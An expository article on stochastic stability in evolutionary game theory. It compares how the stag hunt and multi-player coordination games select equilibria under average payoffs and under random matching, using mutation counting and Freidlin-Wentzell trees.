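# Stochastic stability in evolutionary games with random multi-player matching and small mutation rates

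## Games, populations and the meaning of stochastic stability

Stochastic stability is a concept in evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population whose members copy whatever has worked well. Many games have more than one outcome at which such a population could settle. If individuals also occasionally switch strategy at random, by mistake or by genetic mutation, the population never settles permanently and eventually passes through every possible mix of strategies. As these random switches become rarer, the population spends nearly all of its time in very few of these mixes, which are called the stochastically stable states.

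Which states are stochastically stable depends on seemingly minor details of the model: whether players earn their payoffs against the whole population or a few randomly chosen partners, how many players take part in each game, whether all players reconsider their strategies at the same time, and how rare random switches are. A small game and a small population are enough to explain the basic ideas.

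### The stag hunt and its two equilibria

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in his *Discourse on Inequality*, told of hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all hold their positions, while any one of them can desert and catch a hare alone. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, makes a two-player game of the story by valuing the stag at 10 units, which the hunters split, and a hare at 3. A hunter's payoff then depends on both choices:

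| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 5 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is an assignment of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In the stag hunt, both hunters going after the stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to hares would drop from 5 to 3. Both going after hares is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to the stag would drop from 3 to 0. Other games can also have more than one equilibrium. A symmetric two-player game, in which both players face the same choices and payoffs, with strategies A and B has the payoff matrix (a, b; c, d). Here a is the payoff to A against A, b to A against B, c to B against A, and d to B against B. If a > c and d > b, both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria, and the game is called a coordination game. In the stag hunt, with A for stag and B for hare,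 a = 5, b = 0 and c = d = 3.

Two criteria for ranking the equilibria disagree in this game. Strategy A is payoff-dominant, or efficient, if a > d, so that everyone is better off when all play A than when all play B. Strategy B is risk-dominant, a notion due to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, if c + d > a + b, which means that B earns more on average against a partner equally likely to play either strategy. Against such a partner a stag hunter expects 2.5 and a hare hunter gets 3, so hare is risk-dominant even though stag is efficient. If the stag were worth 14, each of two stag hunters would get 7, the average against such a partner would rise to 3.5, and stag would be both efficient and risk-dominant.

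The same comparison works for a whole population. If a share x of it plays A, then A earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and B earns cx + d(1 − x). The two are equal at

x* = (d − b) / (d − b + a − c),

which is 3/5 in the stag hunt. Above x* strategy A pays better, and below it B does. A player who plays A with probability x* against others who do the same can gain nothing by changing, so x* is a Nash equilibrium too, a mixed one. A little algebra shows that x* exceeds one half precisely when c + d > a + b. In other words, B is risk-dominant when A needs more than half the population on its side before it pays.

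The evolutionarily stable strategy, introduced by John Maynard Smith, is a refinement of Nash equilibrium from biology. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everybody plays it, a small number of mutants playing something else die out. Stag is evolutionarily stable because hare-hunting mutants always earn 3, while stag hunters earn more than that as long as mutants make up less than two fifths of the population. Hare is also evolutionarily stable, and resists stag-hunting mutants up to a share of three fifths. The mixed equilibrium is not, because a few extra stag hunters make stag the better choice and so attract more. Evolutionary stability therefore rules out the mixed equilibrium but does not help choose between stag and hare.

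Nor does it help to write down an explicit process of growth. In the replicator equation, the standard deterministic model of a very large population, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average payoff. For two strategies this gives

dx/dt = (a − c + d − b) · x(1 − x)(x − x*).

A population that begins with 61 per cent stag hunters ends up hunting only stag, and one that begins with 59 per cent ends up hunting only hare. The starting points that lead to an outcome make up its basin of attraction. Hare has the larger basin, three fifths of the range, but under the equation a population never leaves the basin it starts in. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing where the population began, and nobody knows that for a convention that is centuries old.

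### A population that copies and makes mistakes

The way out is to account for the finite size of real populations and the mistakes their members make, both of which the replicator equation leaves out. Let the state z be the number of individuals playing A in a population of n. In each period, individuals are matched at random into groups of g to play the game (g = 2 in the stag hunt above), and each receives a payoff. Selection then changes z. In *Stochastic stability in three-player games* (Kamiński, Miękisz and Zaborowski, 2018), z rises if the mean payoff of A is higher than that of B, falls if it is lower, and stays the same if the two are equal. It also stays the same at z = 0 and z = n, since nobody can copy a strategy that nobody is playing.

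This description leaves open how the mean payoff is defined and how many players revise at once. The mean payoff may be what a strategy would earn on average against the whole population, or what its players actually earned in this period's groups. Players may revise all at once, one per period, or each independently with probability τ.

Without mistakes, a population that reaches z = 0 or z = n never leaves, so these states are absorbing. In a coordination game without exact payoff ties, every other state eventually leads to one of the two. Each absorbing state still has a basin of attraction, the set of states from which the mistake-free process can end there, but random matching can make the basins overlap. For example, suppose four hunters are matched in two pairs and two of them hunt stag. With probability 1/3, the stag hunters are paired with each other and earn 5 while the others earn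 3, so stag spreads. Otherwise, each stag hunter meets a hare hunter and earns nothing, so hare spreads. The state z = 2 therefore belongs to both basins.

With mutation, a revising player has a small probability ε of taking the strategy opposite to the one the selection rule prescribes. Even a small ε changes the long-run behavior of the population. The process is a Markov chain (a random process whose next state depends only on the present one) with n + 1 states. Since any reviser may now end up with either strategy, the population can get from any state to any other in a finite number of periods, which makes the chain irreducible.

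An irreducible chain with finitely many states has exactly one stationary distribution μ. Its weights μ(z) add up to 1, and if they give the probabilities of the states today, they also give them tomorrow. Over the long run, μ(z) is the share of time the population spends in state z, whatever the starting point. This is because the process is certain to return to any given state again and again, and each return starts a fresh excursion with the same odds as the last. Long-run shares are averages over these excursions, and the time before the first visit becomes negligible. Because the population can also stay in the same state from one period to the next, the chain has no fixed cycle, so μ also gives the probability of finding the population in each state at a single distant date.

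### Foster and Young's definition

For a fixed ε every state has positive weight, so the stationary distribution alone does not rule anything out. It does concentrate, however, and the concentration sharpens as mistakes become rare. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, made a definition out of this. They regarded the evolutionarily stable strategy as a useful tool that nonetheless misses long-run stability when a system is subject to random effects. The notion they put forward differs from it, and also from an attractor of deterministic dynamics. In the notation used here, and writing μ^ε for the stationary distribution at mutation rate ε, a state z is stochastically stable if

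lim μ^ε(z) > 0 as ε → 0, with n fixed.

Stochastic stability differs from evolutionary stability in that the shocks never stop. An evolutionarily stable strategy only has to survive one small invasion. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) emphasize mutations that can occur in every period, and find that these drastically reduce the set of equilibria. If mistakes keep occurring, enough of them eventually coincide to push the population out of any basin of attraction, so the basins are compared by how often this happens. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, notes that older refinements of Nash equilibrium also use small trembles, but only as hypothetical slips in the players' minds against which a strategy should be robust. In the evolutionary models, the trembles actually occur and move the population.

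The stationary distribution can be highly concentrated even before any limit is taken, as a computed example in Sandholm's survey *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* shows. The game is a stag hunt in which stag pays 3 if the partner also hunts it and hare pays 2 regardless. A hundred players revise one at a time, choosing the better strategy against the current population 95 per cent of the time and the worse one otherwise. The deterministic version has two stable rest points, with 5 and 95 per cent of players hunting stag. In the stationary distribution, nearly all the weight lies on states in which between 88 and 100 players hunt hare. A population that starts near all-stag stays there for a long time but eventually leaves, and the jump from stag to hare is far more likely than the jump back. Both jumps are very unlikely in any given period, but the long-run share of time spent near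 each rest point depends only on their relative odds.

### Trees, and counting mutations

Finding μ directly means solving n + 1 simultaneous equations, and the solution usually comes out as a tangle of terms with opposite signs. A formula of Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell avoids this. For a state X, an X-tree is a set of arrows, one leaving each state other than X, such that following the arrows from anywhere leads to X. Multiply the transition probabilities along all the arrows of a tree, add up these products over all X-trees, and let q(X) be the total. Then

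μ(X) = q(X) / Σ q(Y), with the sum over all states Y.

This works because the q's satisfy the condition for a stationary distribution, that the flow of probability out of each state equals the flow into it. Adding an arrow from X to another state turns an X-tree into a diagram with one loop, which runs through X. Summing over all such diagrams gives q(X) times the probability of leaving X, which is the flow out of X. Each diagram can also be built from a tree that leads to the state just before X on the loop, by adding the arrow from that state to X. The same sum is therefore also the flow into X.

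Consider a chain with just two states, X and Y, in which the probability of going from X to Y in one period is ε² and the probability of going from Y to X is ε³. There is one X-tree, the arrow from Y to X, so q(X) = ε³. Likewise q(Y) = ε². Hence

μ(X) = ε³ / (ε² + ε³) = ε / (1 + ε) and μ(Y) = 1 / (1 + ε).

At ε = 0.1 the chain spends 91 per cent of its time in Y, and at ε = 0.01 it spends 99 per cent. This share approaches 100 per cent as ε goes to zero, so only Y is stochastically stable, even though both transition probabilities also go to zero.

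The number of trees grows rapidly with the number of states. Ten players and two strategies produce eleven states, each with up to 11⁹ trees, or more than two billion. Adding them all up is unnecessary for small ε because every term in the formula is positive, so no terms cancel, and each q(X) behaves like its lowest power of ε as ε shrinks. Each mutation that a transition requires contributes one factor of ε, so the lowest power comes from the trees that use the fewest mutations.

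Suppose that X and Y are the only absorbing states and that without mutations the population always ends in one of them. Let m(X→Y) be the least number of mutations that can carry the population from X to Y, and define m(Y→X) likewise. Every X-tree contains a path from Y to X, so it uses at least m(Y→X) mutations. Some X-tree uses exactly that many, because the remaining states can drift to X or Y without mutations. So q(X) is of order ε to the power m(Y→X), and q(Y) is of order ε to the power m(X→Y). The share of any other state Z tends to 0, because any Z-tree can be turned into a tree for X or Y with fewer mutations by letting Z drift to one of these states and deleting the arrow that left it, which required a mutation. If m(X→Y) < m(Y→X), then μ(Y) tends to 1 as ε goes to zero, so comparing the two numbers identifies the limit without computing the distribution. If they are equal, both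 states keep a positive share, and the shares depend on the coefficients of the powers of ε.

The two-state chain can also be used to compare two states of a larger chain. Blume points out that one can observe a larger chain only when it is in one of two chosen states, A or B, and the ratio of their long-run weights stays the same. The weight of A divided by the weight of B equals the probability that the chain, starting from B, reaches A before returning to B, divided by the probability that it, starting from A, reaches B before returning to A. When A and B are uniform populations, these probabilities shrink like ε raised to the respective transition costs.

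Two hunters and nobody else make the smallest population in which to check the rule. With the payoffs 5, 0, 3 and 3, let both revise every period. At z = 2 the selection rule keeps both on stag. At z = 1 the lone stag hunter has earned 0 and the other 3, so the rule prescribes hare for both, and at z = 0 both stay with hare. It takes one mistake to get from all-stag to all-hare: one hunter slips, and in the next period the other follows. Going back takes two mistakes in the same period. The three trees for each state give

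q(0) = 2ε − 5ε² + 4ε³, q(1) = 4ε² − 4ε³, q(2) = ε²,

and these add up to 2ε. The pair therefore hunts stag together a share ε/2 of the time. At ε = 0.01 that is half of one per cent, with the hunters divided for 2 per cent of the time and both after hares for the remaining 97.5. Doubling the value of the stag, or multiplying it by a hundred, would alter none of these figures, since a stag hunter alone still earns nothing. Payoffs matter only through the number of mistakes that they make necessary.

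In larger populations that number depends on how players earn their payoffs. Mailath and colleagues assume that each strategy earns its average payoff against everyone, and find that the risk-dominant strategy is stochastically stable. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo assume that players earn payoffs only from the partners they are randomly matched with, and find that the efficient strategy is stochastically stable instead.

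### How long the long run is

A stochastically stable state may be a poor guide to what an observer will see. In the two-state chain with ε = 0.01, an average stay in X lasts 10,000 periods and an average stay in Y lasts a million. A population that starts in X is still there after a thousand periods with probability about 0.9, even though X has less than one per cent of the long-run weight. Lowering ε to 0.001 raises Y's long-run weight to 99.9 per cent, but it also lengthens the average stay in X to a million periods.

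When a transition needs many mutations at once, the expected wait can be extremely long. If ten particular players must all mutate in the same period, each with probability 0.01, the chance is one in 10²⁰. At one period per second, the expected wait is about three trillion years, roughly two hundred times the age of the universe. Over any much shorter horizon, the starting point determines the outcome. Sandholm makes this precise for models in which payoffs depend on the population's overall mix. Over any fixed length of time, a large enough population stays close to the path of the deterministic equation with probability close to one. A large population that begins with 61 per cent stag hunters will therefore move to stag and stay there over any realistic period of observation, even where hare is the only stochastically stable strategy.

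## Average payoffs versus payoffs from a single random match

How many mistakes it takes to move a population from one convention to another depends on what the players earn along the way, and the two basic models of the subject compute those earnings differently. Both have n players, with n even, of whom z play A. In the average-payoff model, which Mailath and colleagues put forward in 1993, every player plays everyone else once in each period. An A player then meets z − 1 other A players and n − z B players, while a B player meets z A players and n − z − 1 other B players. The mean payoffs per game are

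π_A = [a(z − 1) + b(n − z)] / (n − 1)

π_B = [cz + d(n − z − 1)] / (n − 1).

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, took the matching literally. Chance splits the population into n/2 pairs, each pair plays one game, and the players compare what the two strategies have actually earned. Let p be the number of mixed pairs, in which an A player meets a B player. Then p of the A players have earned b, and the other z − p, who met one another, have earned a. With the B players counted in the same way, the formulas become, as Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, writes them,

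π_A = [a(z − p) + bp] / z

π_B = [cp + d(n − z − p)] / (n − z).

With average payoffs, the number of A players, z, determines which strategy earns more, but after a single random match either strategy can be ahead at the same z, depending on the number of mixed pairs, p. The A players outside mixed pairs are matched with each other, so p and z are either both even or both odd. Also, p cannot exceed z or n − z.

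We can compare the models on a single game, the stag hunt from Sandholm's computed example, where a = 3, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 2. Stag (A) is again efficient and hare (B) is risk-dominant. All 30 hunters revise at once and, apart from mistakes, adopt whichever strategy has just earned more.

### Thirty hunters who all meet

A hare hunter earns 2 whatever the others do, and a stag hunter earns 3(z − 1)/29 on average when there are z stag hunters. A stag hunter therefore earns more than a hare hunter when there are 21 stag hunters (60/29, or about 2.07) but less when there are 20 (57/29, or about 1.97). A population of hare hunters switches to stag only if 21 of them mutate in the same period, because after 20 mutations everyone returns to hare. A population of stag hunters switches to hare if 10 of them mutate, which leaves 20. All-hare is the only stochastically stable state because it takes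 more mutations to leave.

The coefficients also favor hare. There are about 14 million ways to choose 21 hunters out of 30 and about 30 million ways to choose 10, so for small ε the time spent at all-stag is about 0.48ε¹¹ times the time spent at all-hare. At ε = 0.01, this ratio is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

The argument works for any coordination game in which A is efficient and B is risk-dominant. Subtracting one payoff formula from the other shows that A is ahead when z exceeds

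z* = n·x* + (a − d) / (a − c + d − b),

where x* is the share of A players in the mixed equilibrium. The second term is a small correction, there because nobody plays against himself. It is positive when A is efficient. And x* is above one half when B is risk-dominant, so z* lies above n/2 for every n. Both transitions have to cross this one threshold, from opposite ends, and the end at all-A is always the nearer. Stag could win here only if it were worth more than 4 to each hunter, since x* would then fall below one half.

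Peyton Young reached the same selection in 1993 with a process in which players don't copy each other. Young's players choose the best reply to others' past plays, about which they have incomplete information, and they occasionally make mistakes. Chance also enters this process because different players hear of different past plays. But a player answers with A only if A makes up more than a share x* of the plays they have heard of, so it still takes more mistakes to establish A than to establish B. Random differences in which past plays people hear of thus affect selection much less than random differences in what they earn.

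### Two mutants who meet

If the same 30 hunters instead meet in 15 random pairs, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and the mistake dies out. Two stag hunters usually earn nothing too, because each meets a hare hunter. But with probability 1/29 they meet each other and both earn 3, more than anyone else, and the other 28 switch to hunting stag. Two mistakes are therefore enough to move the whole population to stag, compared with 21 in the average-payoff model.

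Now suppose m hunters in an all-stag population slip and hunt hares. They lower the stag hunters' average most when each meets a different stag hunter, who then earns nothing. The average is then 3(30 − 2m)/(30 − m). For m = 7 this is 48/23, or about 2.09, still better than hare. For m = 8 it is 42/22, or about 1.91, and everyone switches to hare. Moving from all-hare to all-stag takes 2 slips and moving back takes 8, so all-stag is the only stochastically stable state.

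Random matching makes the basins of attraction overlap, as it did for the four hunters matched in two pairs. Under average payoffs, states 0 to 20 lead to hare and states 21 to 30 lead to stag. Under random matching, hare can take over from any state up to 22, and stag can take over from any state from 2 upward except 3. When three hunters go for the stag, at least one of them must meet a hare hunter, so their payoffs are at best 3, 3 and 0. That is an average of 2, which only equals the payoff from hunting hare.

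An unlikely draw of partners adds nothing to the transition cost, because its probability does not shrink with ε. Two particular hunters meet with probability 1/29 however rare mistakes become, whereas each further mistake multiplies the probability of the transition by another factor of ε.

Luck in matching helps both strategies, but it helps the efficient strategy, A, far more. Two A players who meet each other earn a, the most that any settled population can earn, however many B players there are. B players earn less than a whether they meet each other (d) or A players (c). They can get ahead only by lowering the A players' average payoff, and for that they must be numerous enough to be the opponents in a large share of the A players' games.

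Moving from all-hare to all-stag requires both members of one of the 15 pairs to slip, which has a probability of about 15ε². Moving from all-stag to all-hare requires exactly one slip in each of 8 pairs. There are 6,435 ways to choose the 8 pairs and 2⁸ ways to choose who slips within them, so the probability is about 1.6 million × ε⁸. The population therefore spends about 110,000ε⁶ times as long at all-hare as at all-stag, which is about one ten-millionth as long when ε = 0.01.

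### The proof for large populations

Miękisz outlines Robson and Vega-Redondo's proof of the result for two-strategy coordination games in general. The proof relies on two facts about the process without mistakes.

There is a number k, the same for all large populations, such that once at least k players choose A, chance matching alone can carry the population to all-A. If the number z of A players is even, they may all meet one another and earn a, while the B players earn d. If z is odd, one A player must meet a B player, and the A players' average is at most a − (a − b)/z. This exceeds d when z is greater than (a − b)/(a − d), and in a large population one mixed pair hardly changes the B players' average. For the stag hunt above, (a − b)/(a − d) = 3, so k = 4, because three A players can average no more than d. At most k mistakes are therefore needed to move any large population from all-B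 to all-A.

The other fact is that all-A can withstand more than k mistakes if the population is large enough. Suppose there are m B players. For given m, the lead of A over B is a straight-line function of the number of mixed pairs p. It would be a − d, which is positive, if p were zero, so if it is negative anywhere, it is negative when every B player meets an A player. In that worst case B is ahead only if

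m > n(a − c) / (2a − b − c).

The right-hand side grows in proportion to n. In the stag hunt it is n/4, or 7.5 for 30 hunters, which is why eight mistakes are needed. Since k stays fixed while this bound grows, a large enough population always needs more mistakes to leave all-A than to reach it, and counting mutations along the trees then shows that all-A is selected. With 300 hunters, it takes 2 mistakes to reach all-A and 76 to leave it under random matching, compared with 201 and 100 under average payoffs. In very small populations the bound is so low that the risk-dominant strategy is selected instead.

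Robson and Vega-Redondo also found that convergence to the efficient equilibrium is relatively fast, which fits the counts, since two simultaneous mistakes are much more common than ten. They extended the result beyond two-strategy games, for instance to games of common interest, in which one outcome is the best for every player. Miękisz calls theirs one of the very few models in which an efficient strategy is stochastically stable even though another strategy is risk-dominant.

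### Copying success and replying well

The 28 hare hunters who copy a lucky pair of stag hunters are making a poor choice by ordinary standards. If only one of them had switched, he would have met a stag hunter with probability 2/29, for an expected payoff of about 0.2, compared with a certain 2 from hunting hares. They gain from switching only because they all switch together. A player who chose the best reply to the current population would have kept hunting hares.

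The efficient result therefore requires players to copy success that comes from actual random matches. Players in the average-payoff model also copy success, but they do not reach the efficient result. Random matching does not produce it either when players choose best replies to the numbers in the population, because such players ignore who met whom.

The size of payoffs therefore matters in a way that game theorists usually expect it not to. Suppose players receive a bonus of 2 whenever their partner hunts hares, whatever they hunt themselves. This adds 2 to both payoffs in the second column, so the matrix changes from (3, 0; 2, 2) to (3, 2; 2, 4). Players can't affect the bonus by their own choice, so best replies don't change. A player still gains 1 by matching a stag hunter and 2 by matching a hare hunter, and x* is still 2/3.

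Miękisz (2019), in *Long-run behavior of games with many players*, observes that adding the same number to every payoff in a column does not change a game's equilibria or strategic character. For example, any coordination game can be reduced to one that pays a − c when both play A, d − b when both play B, and nothing otherwise. The risk-dominant strategy is then the one with the larger of these two payoffs. The stag hunt becomes (1, 0; 0, 2). Subtracting 2 from every entry of the game with the bonus gives the same matrix, and subtracting the same number from all four payoffs never changes which strategy earns more.

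The bonus has little effect in the average-payoff model. Stag now earns more when z is at least 20 instead of 21, and this change comes entirely from the correction term in z*. Leaving Hare takes 20 mutations and leaving Stag takes 11, so Hare remains stochastically stable.

Under random matching, the result reverses. If two hare hunters in an all-stag population meet, they earn 4 each while the stag hunters earn 3, so two mistakes can lead to all-hare. Moving from all-hare to all-stag takes 16 mistakes. With 16 stag hunters and 14 hare hunters, every hare hunter may be matched with a stag hunter. The hare hunters then earn 2, and the stag hunters average 34/16, or about 2.13, because two of them met each other. With 15 of each, the best matching for the stag hunters pairs each of them with a hare hunter, and everyone earns 2.

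| Payoffs (a, b; c, d), n = 30 | How players meet | Mistakes from all-B to all-A | Mistakes from all-A to all-B | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0; 2, 2) | Everyone meets everyone | 21 | 10 | All-B |
| (3, 0; 2, 2) | One random match | 2 | 8 | All-A |
| (3, 2; 2, 4) | Everyone meets everyone | 20 | 11 | All-B |
| (3, 2; 2, 4) | One random match | 16 | 2 | All-B |

Adding a large enough constant to the right column can turn any coordination game with an efficient A into one with an efficient B without changing the best replies. A criterion that depends only on best replies, such as risk dominance, therefore cannot predict what happens under random matching. This sensitivity to the constant looks like a defect if the players are people who reason about their choices. It is less strange for animals, or for people who copy whoever is visibly doing well, because strategies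 spread in these populations according to the payoffs they earned, including the part due to the partner's choice.

### Does a long series of matches restore the average?

A single match per period can seem artificial, because people usually deal with many partners before they reconsider how they behave, and luck evens out over many matches. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009) discuss this argument in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*. Average-payoff models assume either that each player meets every other exactly once per period or that players meet at random infinitely often, and Ellison and colleagues find neither assumption compelling as it stands. The more plausible defense is that players meet often, so the noise from matching is small and has little effect. The law of large numbers implies that the noise is small when players meet often, but its effect need not be small in this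 case.

Suppose the 30 hunters play 29 rounds before they revise their strategies. If the rounds are scheduled so that each pair meets exactly once, the payoffs equal the averages and hare is stochastically stable. If the matching is random instead, two stag hunters among 28 hare hunters can still earn more than the hare hunters. They need an average above 2, so they must meet each other in at least 20 of the 29 rounds. The probability of that is about 4 in 10²³, but it doesn't depend on ε, so it exceeds any positive power of ε once ε is small enough. Moving from all-hare to all-stag therefore still takes two mistakes, and the reverse still takes eight.

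The same holds for any finite number of rounds R. A strategy can be ahead on average over R rounds only if it is ahead in at least one of them, and a draw that puts it ahead in one round can occur in all R. So a strategy can be ahead over R rounds exactly when it can be ahead in a single round. Ellison and colleagues prove more generally that, in two-strategy models where players switch only to the strategy that earned more, the set of states from which the population is certain to end at a given uniform state is the same for every finite R. This set can grow only when R becomes infinite.

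They illustrate the growth with an example devised by Robson and Vega-Redondo, in which two A players who meet earn √3 each, an A player who meets a B player earns 0, and B always earns 1. The value √3 rules out ties. For every finite R, a population with two A players (state 2) may escape to all-A, because the two meet in all R rounds with probability 1/(n − 1)^R, so only states 0 and 1 are certain to end at all-B. With infinitely many rounds, each of the two A players earns √3/(n − 1), which is less than 1 in any population of four or more, so state 2 also ends at all-B.

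The reply to the objection is that the efficient strategy is stochastically stable as ε goes to zero for any finite number of rounds R, and the average-payoff result appears only when R is infinite. If ε is held fixed, however, enough rounds bring back the average-payoff behavior.

In simulations with realistic mistake rates, the change is gradual. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, treat the two models as the ends of a range, from one partner per period to all of them, and study the cases in between. They placed between 20 and 60 players on a circle and let each play a coordination game against a random selection of neighbors. The efficient strategy had a payoff of 1 against itself and 0 otherwise, and the risk-dominant one had a payoff of 0.7 against itself and 0.5 against the other. Players made mistakes between 1 and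 10 per cent of the time. In about 1.12 million runs with randomly chosen settings, players coordinated less on the efficient strategy when they interacted more, whether they had more neighbors or met the same neighbors more often. These players copied the most successful individual they could see instead of the strategy with the best average, so the runs do not directly test either theorem. They do support the mechanism behind both, because the efficient strategy did best where a few good encounters could stand out.

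## Games with more than two players when everyone meets everyone

In pairwise games, randomness in the matching determined whether the efficient or the risk-dominant strategy prevailed. Larger groups can change the outcome even when matching is not random. Suppose that every possible group of g players forms once in each period, so that each strategy earns its expected payoff against the whole population. Any difference from the two-player results is then due to group size.

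### Three players and six payoffs

Many interactions involve more than two individuals at once. Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, mention the carousel feeding of killer whales, a form of cooperative hunting that biologists can model as a stag hunt with many players. The simplest case has three players who face the same choices and payoffs. A player's payoff then depends on the player's own strategy and on how many of the two co-players choose A:

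| Co-players who choose A | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| A earns | a1 | b1 | c1 |
| B earns | a2 | b2 | c2 |

In Kamiński and colleagues' three-player stag hunt, a stag is worth 6, a hare is worth 1, and catching a stag takes all three hunters. A player who hunts stag (A) earns 2 if both others do too and 0 otherwise, while a player who hunts hare (B) always earns 1.

No pair of two-player games can reproduce these payoffs. If each hunter played a separate two-player game with each companion and added up the results, a stag hunter with one stag-hunting companion would earn 1, exactly halfway between the payoffs with two and with none. In the three-player hunt this hunter earns 0, because the value of one companion's help depends on whether the other companion helps too.

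Players who compare the two strategies need only the differences between them, which are

a = a1 − a2, b = b2 − b1 and c = c2 − c1.

The numbers a, b and c replace the four payoffs of the two-player matrix. A's payoff minus B's is a when both co-players choose A, −b when one does, and −c when neither does. In the three-hunter game, a, b and c all equal 1, so these differences are 1, −1 and −1. A three-player game offers the same incentives as a pair of two-player games only if the three differences are evenly spaced, which requires b = (c − a)/2.

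### Evolutionary stability in groups

*Multi-player matrix games* (Broom, Cannings and Vickers, 1997) extends the evolutionarily stable strategy to groups of any size. Suppose that a small share s of the population plays a mutant strategy, everyone else plays the resident one, and a player's g − 1 co-players are drawn at random from this mixture. The resident strategy is stable against the mutant if it earns more than the mutant whenever s is below some positive threshold. It is evolutionarily stable if this holds for every mutant, including those who randomize between A and B.

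When the mutant share s is small, the probability that exactly j co-players are mutants shrinks like the jth power of s. The comparison of the two strategies' payoffs therefore starts with groups in which all co-players are residents. If the payoffs are equal there, the comparison moves to groups with one mutant co-player, then two, and so on until the payoffs differ. The resident strategy is stable if it earns more at that point. A two-player game needs only two comparisons, which amount to Maynard Smith's original test.

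In a two-player game, one barrier protects an evolutionarily stable strategy against all mutants. This can fail in larger groups when there are many strategies. Blanc and Hansen cite a four-player example by Igal Milchtaich in which each mutant faces a positive barrier, but no single positive barrier works for all of them. Stability is also harder to check in larger groups. For five-player games with arbitrarily many strategies, Blanc and Hansen prove that checking it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution.

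Neither difficulty arises with two strategies, because a mutant can only raise or lower the share of A in the population. Bukowski and Miękisz (*Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, 2004) show that a share x of A players is evolutionarily stable exactly when A earns more at shares just below x and B earns more at shares just above it. They also show that the stable shares are the ones that attract nearby populations under the replicator equation.

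### Mixed equilibria and the three classes

If a share x of a large population plays A, a player has two A co-players with probability x², one with probability 2x(1 − x) and none with probability (1 − x)². A's expected lead over B is therefore

w(x) = ax² − 2bx(1 − x) − c(1 − x)².

A mixed equilibrium is a share strictly between 0 and 1 at which w(x) = 0. Dividing by (1 − x)² and writing r = x/(1 − x) for the number of A players per B player gives

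ar² − 2br − c = 0, so that r = [b ± √(b² + ac)] / a.

Each positive r corresponds to one mixed equilibrium, with x = r/(1 + r). In terms of x the same roots are

x = [(b − c) ± √(b² + ac)] / (a + 2b − c),

unless the denominator is zero, in which case x = c/(a + c). The signs of a and c determine which roots count, and Bukowski and Miękisz use them to sort the games. Leaving aside exact ties, there are three classes.

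**When a and c are both positive**, the game is a coordination game, in which each strategy is the best reply to itself. The square root exceeds |b|, so only the plus sign gives a positive r. The resulting share x* is unstable because B does better below it and A does better above it. All-A and all-B are both evolutionarily stable.

Suppose a > 0 and c < 0, so that A has a higher payoff than B when both co-players choose A and also when neither does. All-A is then evolutionarily stable and all-B is not. If b is below √|ac|, A has the higher payoff at every share of A, so no other strategy is evolutionarily stable. If b is larger, B's advantage with exactly one A co-player gives it the higher payoff over a middle range of shares. The population then has a stable mixture at the lower end of this range, and an unstable mixture at the upper end separates it from all-A. A two-player game cannot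 have both a stable mixture and a stable all-A, because a stable mixture there is always the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

When a and c are both negative, each strategy earns a higher payoff when it is rare, and the single mixed equilibrium is stable. A positive r requires the minus sign before the square root, because a and b − √(b² + ac) are both negative. With a = c = −1 and b = 1, the minus sign gives x = 0.29. Kamiński and colleagues carry over the plus sign from the coordination games, which would give x = 1.71, but a share cannot exceed 1.

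The equation in r also limits the number of equilibria in larger groups. For groups of g, it is a polynomial whose coefficients have the same signs as A's payoff leads over B with 0, 1, 2, …, g − 1 A co-players. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive roots equals the number of sign changes in this sequence or is smaller by an even number. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, 2013) develops this connection for any group size and observes that most multi-player games in the literature have at most two sign changes.

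A four-player game can have up to three mixed equilibria. Bukowski and Miękisz construct one in which A's payoff minus B's is proportional to 9, −13, 13 and −9 when zero, one, two and three of the other players choose A. The equilibria are at x = 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, where x is the fraction of the population playing A. The outer two are stable, so the population can settle at either one, depending on where it starts.

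### Counting mistakes with average payoffs

In coordination games, the rule for stochastic stability carries over from pairs. A large population of n needs about nx* mistakes to get from all-B to all-A and about n(1 − x*) to get back. The strategy with the larger basin of attraction is therefore stochastically stable, and for A that means x* < 1/2. Because w is negative below x* and positive above it, this is the same as w(1/2) > 0, or

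a > 2b + c.

A is stochastically stable if it is the best reply when each co-player plays A with probability one half. The same holds in larger groups as long as A's payoff advantage changes sign only once as the number of co-players playing A grows.

This agrees with Kim (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection in n-Person Coordination Games*, who obtained a unique stochastically stable equilibrium for symmetric two-strategy coordination games with any number of players. Kim's model is called random matching, but its players respond to expected payoffs, so it belongs with the average-payoff models. Maruta and Okada (2009), in *Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games with Multiple Populations*, write out the calculation behind Kim's result. Starting from a uniform state, they find the smallest number of mistakes at which the other strategy's expected payoff catches up, using the same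 binomial weights as in w(x). This number is the distance from the uniform state to the threshold.

The middle payoff difference, b, can reverse the choice that a and c alone would suggest. In a hunt where a stag is worth 21, a hare is worth 2 and catching the stag takes all three hunters, a stag hunter earns 7 or nothing. The leads of A, hunting stag, with no, one and two A co-players are therefore −2, −2 and 5. A pair of two-player games with the same leads at the two ends would have evenly spaced leads of −2, 1.5 and 5, so the threshold would be 2/7 (0.286) and stag would have a much larger basin than hare. In the three-player hunt, the threshold solves 7x² = 2, so x* = 0.535 and hare is stochastically stable. With 30 hunters, it takes 17 mistakes to move from all-hare to all-stag and 14 to move back.

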